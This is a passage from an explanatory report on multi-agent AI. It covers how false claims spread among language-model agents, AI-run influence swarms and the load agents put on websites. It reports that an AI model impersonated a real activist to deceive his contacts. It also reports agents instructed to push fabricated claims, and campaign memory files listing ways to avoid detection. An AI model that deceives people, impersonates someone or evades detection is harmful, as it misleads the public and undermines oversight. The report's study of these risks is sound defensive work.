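The agents that coordinated usually had a reason to. In the naming game, an agent scored only if its partner made the same choice, and OpenAI's agents all faced the same kind of evaluation. A Moltbook agent had a checklist to complete and gained nothing if another agent did well.

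Memory also helps, because agents can't build on exchanges they have no record of. Naming-game agents could see their recent rounds, and OpenAI's agents could read what others had left on the message board. 10a Labs describes memory files that carry information between Moltbook agents' sessions, so Zerhoudi and colleagues are probably too sweeping when they describe these agents as having no lasting memory. But even an agent with such a file had little reason to remember another agent it might never meet again.

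Moltbook also gave agents very little useful feedback. In the two games, agents learned after every round how well they had done. On Moltbook, 54% of posts and 97% of comments received no upvotes, and the number of upvotes a post received was almost unrelated to its length or whether it contained a link. Feng and colleagues found that agents respond to social rewards, but most agents on Moltbook rarely received any.

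These comparisons are loose because the settings also differed in their models, size and ownership. In the games, the AI Village and the OpenAI evaluation, a single organisation or research team ran all the agents, so these cases don't show that agents belonging to strangers would coordinate as well. Moltbook brought different owners' agents together but gave them little to coordinate on. Personal agents that plan a trip for two friends would be a better test, because they act for different people but share a goal, and their users will notice if they book different weekends.

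## How false claims spread among agents

A false claim can enter a group of agents through a model's own error, such as the contact list that an agent in the AI Village invented, or through a web page or message that somebody planted. Once another agent accepts the claim, that agent may repeat it, publish it where others will find it, or store it in memory and act on it later.

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how paid services filled the web with promotional articles for a smart wristband that did not exist. Several AI assistants later recommended it to ordinary users as a top choice.

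The wristband's promoters lied, but the assistants that recommended it were not trying to deceive anyone. A platform can ban a liar, while an agent that made an honest error may only need a correction. Either way, the next agent receives the same false claim and usually can't tell how it began.

*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote or helped write about a third of newly published web text. This text isn't necessarily wrong, but an agent looking for a second source may find only text in which another model repeats the first.

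### From a planted article to a recommendation

Yu and colleagues followed false claims along this whole path by building a small simulated web for six agents to use. They instructed one agent, the *fabricator*, to promote a false claim and the other five to judge it. The 540 claims all concerned things that do not exist, such as a seventh member of the pop group IVE. In each of ten rounds, every agent searched the web, read its neighbours' latest messages, said whether it accepted the claim and updated its memory. The fabricator published a supporting article each round, as did any honest agent that accepted the claim.

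When the researchers asked the ten models about the claims directly, none accepted more than about 9%. After ten rounds with a fabricator, average acceptance among the honest agents was 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 40% for Claude Opus 5, 50% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B. Larger models were not always more resistant, as the much smaller Qwen3-8B accepted 85%, less than Qwen3-32B.

Web search accounted for most of the spread of false claims. In groups of Qwen3-8B agents, acceptance reached 85% with search alone, compared with 27.5% with conversation alone and 7% with memory alone. Barring honest agents from publishing lowered acceptance by only about one percentage point, because the fabricator's articles were enough on their own.

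The experiment's set-up made false claims easy to accept. Agents searched for the exact wording of the claim, and the background pages never mentioned the invented person or product, so nothing directly contradicted the fabricator. The results therefore apply best to new claims, like the one about the wristband. The agents also had to take a position in every round, whereas those on Moltbook mostly ignored each other. The experiment shows what can happen once agents consider a claim, but it doesn't measure how often they come across one.

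False claims also affected later decisions. After the ten rounds, the researchers asked honest agents to recommend three items of the relevant kind. The nonexistent item appeared in about 15% of answers from the two Claude models, 36% from GPT-5.5 and 76% from Qwen3-32B. Letting the agents search again lowered these figures by only a few percentage points.

### How many endorsements an agent needs

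Banerjee and Moghaddas measured how an agent's chance of accepting a claim depends on how many others have accepted it. They gave a language model the role of Morgan, "a reasonable person", and a forecast such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston". They told the model that *k* of Morgan's ten peers had accepted the forecast as true and that the others had not given an opinion. The model had to answer with one word, ADOPT or DECLINE.

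A language model gives every possible next piece of text a score before it picks one. For every *k* from 0 to 10, Banerjee and Moghaddas converted the difference between the scores for the two answers into a probability, so they did not have to ask the same question many times.

The resulting curve is S-shaped. The first endorsements change little, the next few turn a probable "no" into a probable "yes", and further ones add little. The *adoption threshold* is the number of endorsing peers at which the probability of a "yes" reaches 50%, which need not be a whole number. For a plausible forecast, the threshold was 3 when the peers were professional meteorologists and 9.4 when they were "people known for spreading rumors".

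A simple formula with the same shape shows how much this difference matters:

p(k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(k − t)))

Here *t* is the threshold and *s* sets how steeply the curve rises. The example uses the two measured thresholds, but the steepness, s = 1.5, is only illustrative. With two expert endorsers, −s(k − t) is −1.5 × (2 − 3) = 1.5. Since exp(1.5) is about 4.5, the probability is 1 ÷ 5.5, or 18%.

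| Endorsing peers | Expert peers (t = 3) | Unreliable peers (t = 9.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Less than 0.1% |
| 2 | 18% | Less than 0.1% |
| 4 | 82% | Less than 0.1% |
| 9 | More than 99% | 35% |
| 10 | More than 99% | 71% |

In this example, going from two expert endorsers to four raises the probability by 64 percentage points. Someone who posed as four meteorologists would therefore gain far more than someone who posed as one, while posing as four rumour-spreaders would achieve almost nothing.

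The threshold also depended on how plausible the claim was and what personality the prompt gave the agent. Credulous agents accepted a claim after one endorsement, while the most sceptical ones never did. Existing beliefs mattered too, and an agent that had read about a heat wave in Boston needed more endorsements before it accepted a forecast of 22°C. Banerjee and Moghaddas tested 27 combinations of claim, source and personality, and found that adding up the three separate effects explained 92% of the variation in thresholds. They suggest that all three work by changing how well the claim fits what the agent already accepts.

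The prompt probably produced some of this behaviour, because it told Morgan, "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too". The experiment is therefore better evidence of where models place a threshold than of whether they would have one without being told. The two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, are small, with about 3 and 7 billion parameters. They saw the number of endorsements but no arguments, and gave one-word answers. All the claims were about the next day's temperature or commuting time, which a model cannot know from its training. The S-shape appeared for both models and both topics, but the thresholds differed.

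### Clusters and belief cascades

Each agent that accepts a claim can make others more likely to accept it, which can start a *belief cascade*. Banerjee and Moghaddas simulated this with 30 agents in two kinds of network. Agents had six neighbours on average in both, but in the clustered network an agent's neighbours were mostly connected to each other. At each step, an undecided agent accepted the claim with the probability that the model gave for the share of its neighbours that believed it.

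About 12% of the agents believed the claim at the start. By the end, an average of 67% believed it in clustered networks and 43% in random ones. With an S-shaped curve, an agent usually needs to hear a claim from several neighbours before believing it. A few believers in a cluster share many of the same neighbours, so together they can convince them. In a random network, the same number of believers are more likely to reach separate agents, each of which hears the claim only once.

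Other experiments found that a network's shape made little difference. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight models with up to 9 billion parameters changed their confidence in a statement after hearing from a peer, then used the measurements to simulate 10,000 agents. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the outcome. The wording of messages and each model's *drift*, its average change in confidence per exchange, mattered much more.

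If a group's average confidence in a false statement starts at 30% and rises by only half a percentage point per exchange, it reaches 100% after 140 exchanges. Groups built on four of the eight models became confident in false claims through small increases like these. Yu and colleagues also found that, for most models, final acceptance of false claims was similar across three network shapes, though for Claude Opus 5 it ranged from 34% to 47%.

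These results are compatible if clustering matters mainly for borderline claims. Banerjee and Moghaddas used a forecast of 36°C in their comparison because models might accept or reject it. If a model already tends to accept a claim from almost anyone, rearranging its neighbours will not change much.

### Why a false consensus outlasts its cause

Banerjee and Moghaddas then tested whether a belief would survive without the pressure that had created it. They measured a second curve for agents that already believed a claim and had to answer MAINTAIN or ABANDON. In the simulation, they raised the share of permanent believers in steps to 40% and then lowered it to zero. Establishing the belief took substantial pressure, especially when the claim was implausible. But once all the agents believed it, they kept believing it after the last permanent believer had become an ordinary agent.

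This happens because most of an agent's peers are undecided before a consensus forms, but all of them believe the claim afterwards. The agents then serve as evidence for each other, so they all still believe the claim when the permanent believers become free to change their minds. But the simulated agents never learned what the temperature turned out to be, so the result shows only that a consensus may not fade by itself.

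False claims can also persist in articles and memories. Yu and colleagues silenced the fabricator halfway through some runs with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B but left its articles online. Five rounds later, acceptance of its claims had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility.

A summary stored in memory can mislead an agent more or less than the conversation it came from. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered alone, then again after other agents had argued for a wrong answer. In a separate memory test, the model answered with only a summary of the group's conversation. The table shows how many originally correct answers became wrong.

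| Model | During the conversation | Later, from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% |

GPT-5 mostly returned to its original answers, but Llama 3.1 8B did worse with the summary. This may be because a summary keeps the group's conclusion but drops the weak arguments for it, leaving fewer flaws for the model to detect.

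Xu and colleagues also tested groups whose members had roles, such as an expert and a doubter whom the others win over. Some of those results are inconsistent, since GPT-5 supposedly lost under 2% of its correct answers when it worked from memory, yet its error rate rose from 18% to 39%. Groups of six were the most persuasive, but the tested models made fewer errors with groups of nine or more than they did alone. Xu and colleagues think such well-coordinated agreement looked suspicious. If so, more endorsers do not always make a false claim more convincing.

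### When discussion corrects errors

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle et al., 2026) studied groups in which no agent tried to deceive the others. Three agents answered questions on common sense, general knowledge and morality. Some of the agents also received a false passage, which the prompt presented as extra information. The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B.

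A group can look resistant to misinformation only because two well-informed agents outvote the third. To separate this effect from that of discussion, Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a vote among three agents that never talked. The same number of agents had read the false passage in both cases.

| Agents with the false passage | Debate compared with separate answers |
|---|---|
| None | About the same |
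| One of three | No better, and 7 to 12 percentage points worse on moral questions |
| Two or three | Often better, by up to 24 points |

Discussion helped most when misinformed agents were in the majority, though Llama-3.3-70B did worse on commonsense questions with discussion than without it. Even after debating, three agents that had all read the false passage scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not read it. The tests used passages that two AI judges had confirmed were misleading, so ordinary errors would probably do less damage.

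A misinformed agent influenced the group because it disagreed more often, not because it was more persuasive than any other agent that disagreed. Other agents adopted its answer more often when it spoke last (24 to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

Discussion is more useful when each agent holds only part of the evidence. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), five agents had to work out where an object ended up after several moves. Each had seen some of the moves, and together they had enough information to find the answer. The researchers ran 120 such stories with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5. Before the agents shared anything, more than 75% of votes were "unknown" and no group had a correct majority. After they shared their evidence and discussed it for three rounds, 72.5% of groups had one.

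Yan and colleagues then had one of the two witnesses to the last move lie. Only 14% of groups found the truth, even though the other witness still reported it. Most of the damage appeared as soon as the agents read each other's testimony. Three rounds of discussion then raised the share of groups with a correct majority by 11 percentage points when no witness lied, and the share with a majority for the false answer by 16 points when one did.

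In a further test with GPT-5.5, the key witness left before the discussion began. The remaining agents found the truth in 93 of 120 stories when the witness had said nothing, but in only 37 when it had lied. Honest agents kept repeating the false account after the witness had left.

### Recording where a claim came from

Five web pages that all copied one forum post are only one source. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether twelve models recognise this, using 100 invented claims that each appeared on several pages but came from one weak source. Seven of the models presented the claim as established in 29 to 96% of cases. The other five, GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models, did so in at most 5%.

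Some of those five models were mainly reacting to the original page's wording, which made its weakness clear. In a second test, every page had the same neutral style and only the citations between them differed. GPT-5.5 accepted 4 of 100 claims with one origin and 93 of 100 with two independent origins. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 68 and 75, so it made little use of the citations. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 responded strongly to the citations.

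Warnings about a source can also get lost when work passes from one step to the next. GPT-4o identified 97 of the 100 weak sources when the researchers asked it directly. But when it later answered from its own summary, it described 76 of the 100 claims as established. Attaching its verdict on the source as a separate label reduced that number to 3.

Jiao and colleagues propose that a capable model check the sources once and attach a label telling later agents whether the sources are independent. With correct labels, four OpenAI models accepted none of 400 weak claims and all 384 well-supported ones. When a poor checker wrongly labelled the sources as independent, the same models accepted 159 of 164 weak claims. The method therefore depends on accurate checking, which is harder on the real web because pages often copy each other without a citation.

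Labels would have only partly solved the problem of the lying witness. They could have shown that many repetitions of the false account originated with one agent. But the true account of the last move also came from one agent, so the group would still have had to decide which witness to believe.

Two other proposals would build records into the system. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents record what evidence changed each stored belief and that software block changes with weak support. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) proposes checking the final summary of a debate against the record, so that the system reports the disagreement if the record does not support the claimed consensus.

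### Checking before agents talk

Becker and colleagues' results favour having agents answer separately when most of them are likely to have good information. A vote without discussion also used only 900 to 4,800 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), compared with 10,000 to 50,000 for a debate. But in Yan and colleagues' stories, agents that had not yet shared their evidence could hardly answer at all. Recording each agent's evidence and first answer before any discussion would suit both cases, because the group could still pool what it knows and later see which agents had changed their answers.

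Agents that have talked with each other for a long time are poor independent checkers. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had 25 agents discuss contested questions for ten rounds and compared them with the same agents writing alone. The agents' opinions became less varied even when they worked alone, but in 98 of 108 runs they ended up less varied after discussion. In 53 runs, every agent that held a position ended up on the same side. Three remedies, including private replies, mostly delayed the loss of variety by about one round. The models were small, and because the questions had no correct answers, the study shows a loss of independence but not a spread of errors.

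Checking claims late in a discussion was less successful. Becker and colleagues added an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote, but this never improved accuracy. Yan and colleagues added three observers who had no evidence of their own but took part in the discussion. Majorities for the false answer became 90% less frequent, but correct majorities became rarer too. Observers like these are useful when a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

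### What scepticism costs

The simplest remedy is to warn agents in the prompt. Becker and colleagues added one sentence saying that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning improved accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 percentage points under voting. When the passage was true or absent, accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The warning therefore seems to reduce accuracy little, if at all, in those cases, though tests of this size could miss a modest drop.

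Xu and colleagues prompted agents to start from their own knowledge and justify any change of answer. This reduced the share of correct answers that GPT-4o abandoned during the conversation from 46% to 18%. A similar reminder from Yu and colleagues only reduced acceptance of claims about newly invented products from 84% to 80%. It probably helped less because no model could have had prior information about those products, whereas GPT-4o could already answer Xu and colleagues' questions correctly.

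Stronger scepticism can make agents reject the truth. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of resisting false claims, then put it in groups where every other agent gave the correct answer. The model abandoned its own correct answer in 38.5% of cases. Adding examples of helpful peers to the training reduced this to 1.1% and kept most of the protection against false claims. False claims from a group with roles overturned 99.5% of the model's correct answers before any training, 18.2% after training only on resistance, and 21.5% after training on both kinds of example.

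In other experiments, sceptical agents also turned down credible claims. Banerjee and Moghaddas's most sceptical agents refused even a plausible forecast that all ten peers had accepted. In the *LaunderBench* tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of the weak claims, but it also accepted only 79% of the well-supported ones, partly because it treated the researchers' placeholder web addresses as suspicious.

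### Correcting a claim after it has spread

Yu and colleagues also tested corrections after the fabricator had stopped. Without any corrections, 84% of the honest agents accepted the false claims at the end. Publishing articles that refuted the claims reduced this to 57%, and sending a correction to every agent reduced it to 28%. By comparison, acceptance was 83% when the original background pages were labelled as official from the start. Corrections have the advantage of targeting a specific claim, but somebody first has to find out that the claim is false.

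These corrections added new information but left the agents' stored memories unchanged. To clear out a false claim, an operator would have to deal with both the memories and the false articles online. Deleting the memories alone would probably achieve little while the articles remained online, because web search was enough to convince most agents, and removing only the articles would leave the memories in place. Records of the kind that Li and colleagues propose would help to find the affected memories.

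A company can send a correction to all its agents, and a marketplace operator can send one to its members' agents, but the open web has no such channel. To correct the assistants that recommended the fake wristband, someone would have had to contact each assistant's maker, get the articles removed, or publish refutations and hope that the assistants found them.

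## Influence campaigns run by groups of agents

People can also use an *AI swarm*, a group of AI-run personas that pose as independent individuals and coordinate to influence human audiences. Governments and marketing firms ran networks of fake accounts long before language models existed, so the question is what the models add.

### How a swarm differs from a bot network

Suppose someone wants a town to vote against a new bridge. An older bot network might post "Vote no, the bridge is a waste of money" from 500 accounts on a fixed schedule. In a swarm of AI agents, one account might pose as a nurse who has complained about her commute for months, and another as a retired engineer who mostly posts about fishing. When a resident replies that the bridge will pay for itself in ten years, the "engineer" disputes the figure. If posts about noise get a better response than posts about cost, the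 whole group switches to noise.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, defines a swarm by five properties. A swarm's personas keep their identities and memories, pursue a shared aim in varied words, adapt to responses as they arrive, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Older influence networks relied on repetition and rigid scripts, which made their accounts suspiciously alike.

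Human oversight is a matter of degree. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, distinguish four levels:

1. People use a model to write, translate or vary their messages.
2. Accounts have distinct personas, but people still direct them.
3. Agents change their messages and targets in response to engagement, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

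As of October 2026, they saw no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expected hybrid operations to come first, in which people provide local knowledge and trusted accounts while models produce content in bulk and translate it.

### Documented campaigns

In an early case close to the third level, a business that sold political influence to clients used Claude to run more than 100 social media accounts (Anthropic, 2025). The model decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post.

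Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine more influence operations, including the seven below. The company rates them on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far content travels, from 1 (one community on one platform) to 6. A high rating doesn't mean that anyone believed the content.

| Operation | Size | What Claude did | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites, 8,913 articles, over 250 commenting accounts | Wrote and slanted articles in an automated pipeline | 2 |
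| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts | Built the platform and rewrote news | 2 |
| Exiled Iranian opposition | At least four operators, over 500 channels scraped | Impersonated an activist in live chats | 2 |
| Pro-Awami League network in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Wrote fixed batches with little oversight | 3 |
| Campaign directed from the UAE | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Followed one set of instructions over hundreds of sessions | 3 |
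| Kenyan political campaign | Batches of 50 tweets | Made prepared messages sound spontaneous | 1 |
| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts | Wrote scripts and helped manage staff | 4 |

Most of these campaigns belong on the first two levels. The Iranian opposition's campaign had more of a swarm's features. Its operators shared an agent whose long-term memory files listed approved sources and ways to avoid detection, so it could keep producing content without a person directing each session. They also had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then talk to his contacts as if it were him. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize they were not talking to him. A committee of people still approved the campaign's content.

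The campaigns with the widest reach didn't depend on autonomous agents. Anthropic found that authentic audiences were largest where state media distributed the content on radio and television. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian campaign built around a fake research centre in Latin America. It was the first campaign OpenAI had disrupted that it rated Category 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of the centre's published research came from local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

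Older methods are still in use. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes a new wave of Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation, ahead of elections in the US, Israel and France. More than 50 fake personas each posted once, and more than 1,000 other accounts then spread those posts under popular, unrelated conversations. This looks more like a bot network than a swarm, because personas that post only once have no history to maintain.

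The clearest claim of greater autonomy comes from the *New York Times*. According to ChinaTechNews.com's summary, *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), groups linked to Iran, China and Israel used agents to create accounts, post and coordinate with limited human input. Iran and China used open-source systems. AI developers would probably miss campaigns like these, because they can monitor their own services but not a model run on a private computer, so their published cases may under-represent the most automated campaigns.

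### The harms and the evidence for them

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues present the harms of swarms as conditional, since much depends on how platforms rank and reward content.

Their main concern is *synthetic consensus*, in which personas from apparently different backgrounds seem to agree and people take this as a sign of what others think. Attempts have been documented, such as the Kenyan tweets. The claim that a swarm's apparent agreement changes people's views is still an inference from research into how people follow their peers. The experiments in the previous section showed that endorsements can sway agents, but this is not evidence about humans.

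Harassment has also been documented, but on a smaller scale than Schroeder, Cha and colleagues forecast. They warn that thousands of personas could adjust their abuse to each reply and drive a victim out of public life before anyone recognises a campaign. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, probably at a Chinese technology company, who asked ChatGPT for comments insulting the dissident Li Ying. The model refused to write personal attacks on him.

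A third possible harm is a general loss of trust, because people who expect fakes everywhere may start to doubt real people too. This harm, too, has mostly been argued rather than demonstrated. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* describes a suggestive case. Viral posts claimed that strikes on the data centres of Yandex, a Russian technology company, had silenced "Russian bots" in political discussions abroad, but Graphika found no notable decline in activity. Some people evidently find it easy to believe that their opponents are bots, but the case doesn't show that AI made them more suspicious.

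The evidence is strongest for web content planted for models to learn from. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to read and get few visitors. They infer that the network is aimed mainly at the software that collects training data. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite Waight and colleagues, who found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data. When Waight and colleagues trained open models further on this material, the models became more favourable towards China's institutions and leaders. None of this shows how much the Pravda network has changed any model that people use.

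Planted content can also influence chatbots that weren't trained on it. Alethea found Doppelgänger's fake articles in Google's index and warned that chatbots, especially Grok, might cite them. The nonexistent smart wristband reached shoppers in much the same way.

### Why many posts may change few minds

Language models make it easy to write posts, but an influence campaign still needs people to read them. Most of the French agency's 8,913 articles drew little visible engagement. OpenAI (2025) reported that Newstop Africa, the main X account of an operation it calls Stop News, had 172 followers, and that none of its posts appeared to have more than four retweets. The operation's YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them or that the media had cited them.

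Audience figures can be misleading. In another campaign, OpenAI found an account with 17,000 followers that had posted for three days in 2014 under a different name and then did not post again for almost a decade. Somebody had probably taken over the account along with its followers. Artificial views are also for sale. The Malaysian platform let its users choose how many to give a target, and Anthropic saw a request for a million on the prime minister's account.

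*Stolen Faces* (Bridgman, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest view count among the recent cases. At least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts used deepfakes of real influencers to push divisive videos about the US–Canada trade war to Canadians. Between August and November they posted 3,201 videos, which had 22.1 million views, or about 6,900 each. Unless many of the views were fake, the videos reached a real audience, but the view count doesn't show how many different people watched or whether any of them changed their minds.

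The people a campaign reaches may already agree with it. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite research by Cinelli and colleagues on clusters of social media users who mainly interact with like-minded people. A persona that joins such a cluster will fit in easily but find few opponents to convert, though it might still make members angrier or more likely to vote.

The best-known study of how influence campaigns affect people examined Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, which people ran by hand. 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Better writing alone would not have made its audience less concentrated. In a more recent state-backed campaign cited by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, the operators published more articles after they adopted AI, and a survey experiment found no loss of credibility. Neither finding measures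 the campaign's effect on opinions.

This record is also biased. Anthropic shut down several campaigns before they could build an audience, which partly explains their low reach.

### Simulated audiences are a poor substitute

Researchers can't ethically release a swarm on a real electorate, so one alternative is to test it on language models that play the voters. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, compared such stand-ins with real people. They used three surveys in which 1,571 participants in the US and South Korea had rated false claims such as "Vaccinated individuals emit Bluetooth signals". They gave models each participant's profile, including age, politics, trust in science and details of friends and discussion partners, then had the models answer the same questions.

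| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between believing and sharing: health | 0.61 | 0.90 to 0.93 |
| Correlation between believing and sharing: climate | 0.42 | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Correlation between believing and sharing: politics | 0.34 | 0.74 to 0.77 |
| Variation in answers that the profile explained | 4 to 23% | 58 to 87% |

Real people often share things they don't believe and keep quiet about things they do. In the simulations, belief and sharing were very closely linked, so a simulated rumour that convinced people would also spread too easily. The simulated people were also far too predictable. Some of the difference from real people may come from the method, since Choi and colleagues averaged several models' answers, which removes random variation.

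Averaging is less likely to explain another difference. Among real people, both attitudes and social networks helped to predict who would believe or share a claim. In the simulations, leaving out the network information made little or no difference. A swarm is supposed to work by imitating a person's social circle, so the simulations are least reliable on the influence that matters most. The two errors could also bias results in opposite directions, which makes a simulated result hard to correct.

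Simulations are better suited to questions that don't involve human judgement. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes a test in which Anthropic has a model run a whole campaign on a moderated mock social network. The test measures what the model can do against a platform's defences, but provides little evidence of whether people would believe the campaign's content.

### Whether repeated agreement works better

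Schroeder, Cha and colleagues accept the 2016 result but think it reflects the limits of human labour, since people could not run thousands of convincing personas around the clock or test endless variations of a message. They reply to sceptics that a swarm persuades through the number and variety of people who seem to agree. Someone who ignores a stranger's post about the bridge might still conclude that the town is against it after seeing similar views from a nurse, an engineer and a dozen others in separate groups. Collective judgement is useful only when people judge independently, and the swarm's personas only appear to do so.

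Doppelgänger's posts also drew little authentic engagement, but it is a weak test of this idea. Its 1,000 accounts reposted other accounts' messages without adding a word, so they hardly looked like neighbours who had reached the same opinion. The impersonated activist is more relevant because the agent started with the trust of his existing contacts and did not have to find an audience. But he had a limited number of contacts, and Anthropic reports that the impersonation accounts sent one fabricated headline to just over 30 people.

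The failures of past influence campaigns are a poor guide to what a swarm could achieve if it can gain acceptance in real communities as easily as it can write posts. But if each persona has to earn attention slowly, as a person does, the ease of generating text matters much less. A useful experiment would show a claim to some people from one account and to others from many seemingly unrelated accounts, then measure both groups' beliefs weeks later. The effect on public opinion remains an open question, as DiResta (2026) also concludes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*.

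### Detecting improbable coordination

Platforms can look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, without judging whether their posts are true. Suppose 10,000 news links are circulating and two accounts each share ten of them at random. On average, they will have 10 × 10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01 links in common, so chance is a very poor explanation if they have seven in common.

But real people don't choose at random. Members of a fan club or a protest movement share the same links at the same time, and Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that genuine grassroots activity is hard to tell from a swarm. They give no error rates for this method against swarms, but an invented example shows why false alarms matter. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's million accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of real accounts. It will flag 900 fake accounts and 9,990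 real ones, so if the platform banned every flagged account, about 92% of those banned would be real people.

Limits on how often each account can post don't help much either. Doppelgänger's amplifiers each posted only about once every 14 minutes, but together they produced about 80 posts a minute. They stood out because most had been set up in bulk on one day. Alethea estimates that they made 150,000 posts in three days. About 38,000 were still visible on 10 October, so X's suspensions had removed roughly three quarters of the posts, but only after they had begun to circulate.

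The French agency made similar mistakes. Its supposedly independent sites shared infrastructure and once published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. A swarm could vary its wording and timing to avoid such matches, but it would still need accounts, servers and web domains, which also leave traces. Investigators also depend on tips from each other. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator through a tip from OpenAI, and the Central African one through a tip from the group All Eyes on Wagner.

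Schroeder, Cha and colleagues suggest testing detectors on simulated swarms. This is more defensible than simulating an audience, because real swarms would also consist of language models. Real attackers could still use methods the testers hadn't thought of.

### Provenance, personhood and payment

Records of where a post or video came from could help people recognise copies. The deepfakes in the Canadian case would be easier to expose if the influencer signed her genuine videos. But most genuine videos have no signature, so a missing one wouldn't prove that a video is fake. Attackers can also hijack verified accounts.

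Requiring proof that a human stands behind each account would make it harder to run a thousand personas. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues favour anonymous proof, to protect dissidents and whistleblowers. Such checks wouldn't stop hybrid campaigns, though. The Latin American researchers who unknowingly worked for Russia would have passed because they were real people.

The same article proposes that platforms pay nothing for content that swarms spread, discount fake engagement when they rank posts, and publish audited figures for bot traffic. Platforms have a reason to resist because fake accounts inflate the numbers that bring in advertising, so the article suggests that advertisers and app stores drop platforms that don't comply. If the discounting worked, the Malaysian platform's million artificial views would be worth little to a buyer. Governments that run campaigns for political ends would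 lose less. Platforms can also discount only the engagement they recognise as fake.

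## Overload of websites and agent services

Agents can harm a website without deceiving anyone, by sending more requests than it can handle. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a position paper in which Cloudflare points out that sites plan their capacity around human limits. People get tired and give up on slow pages, while agents run day and night, work in parallel and wait through delays that no person would tolerate.

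### How one request becomes many

Someone shopping for shoes might compare ten pairs, but an agent can check every shop it finds because loading more pages takes its user no extra effort. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, the researcher Sandi Besen estimates that one question to a research agent triggers about 20 searches.

Delegation multiplies requests further. Suppose an agent planning a trip calls three other agents, each of those calls three more, and this continues for four steps:

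| Step | New calls | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 | 27 | 39 |
| 4 | 81 | 120 |

One request from a person has now produced 120 further calls. If each agent called only two others, the total would be 30.

Failed calls add more load when agents retry them. Suppose each agent in a chain makes up to three attempts, and each new attempt makes the agents below it start over. A fault at the fourth step then causes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 attempts to reach a service that is already failing.

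However, sites that host software documentation typically see only one or two requests per session from an agent, according to *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026). AI search agents also reuse pages they have already processed to answer other users (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026), so one request can replace several human visits. Agents therefore probably add most to the load when they compare many options or delegate, and may reduce it when they look up a single fact.

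### Bots, crawlers and agents in the traffic figures

On 3 June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken people on the web, which he had expected to happen at the end of 2027. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages. This figure covers every kind of automated program, including the crawlers that search engines have used for decades, although the headline of SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) attributed the whole share to AI agents.

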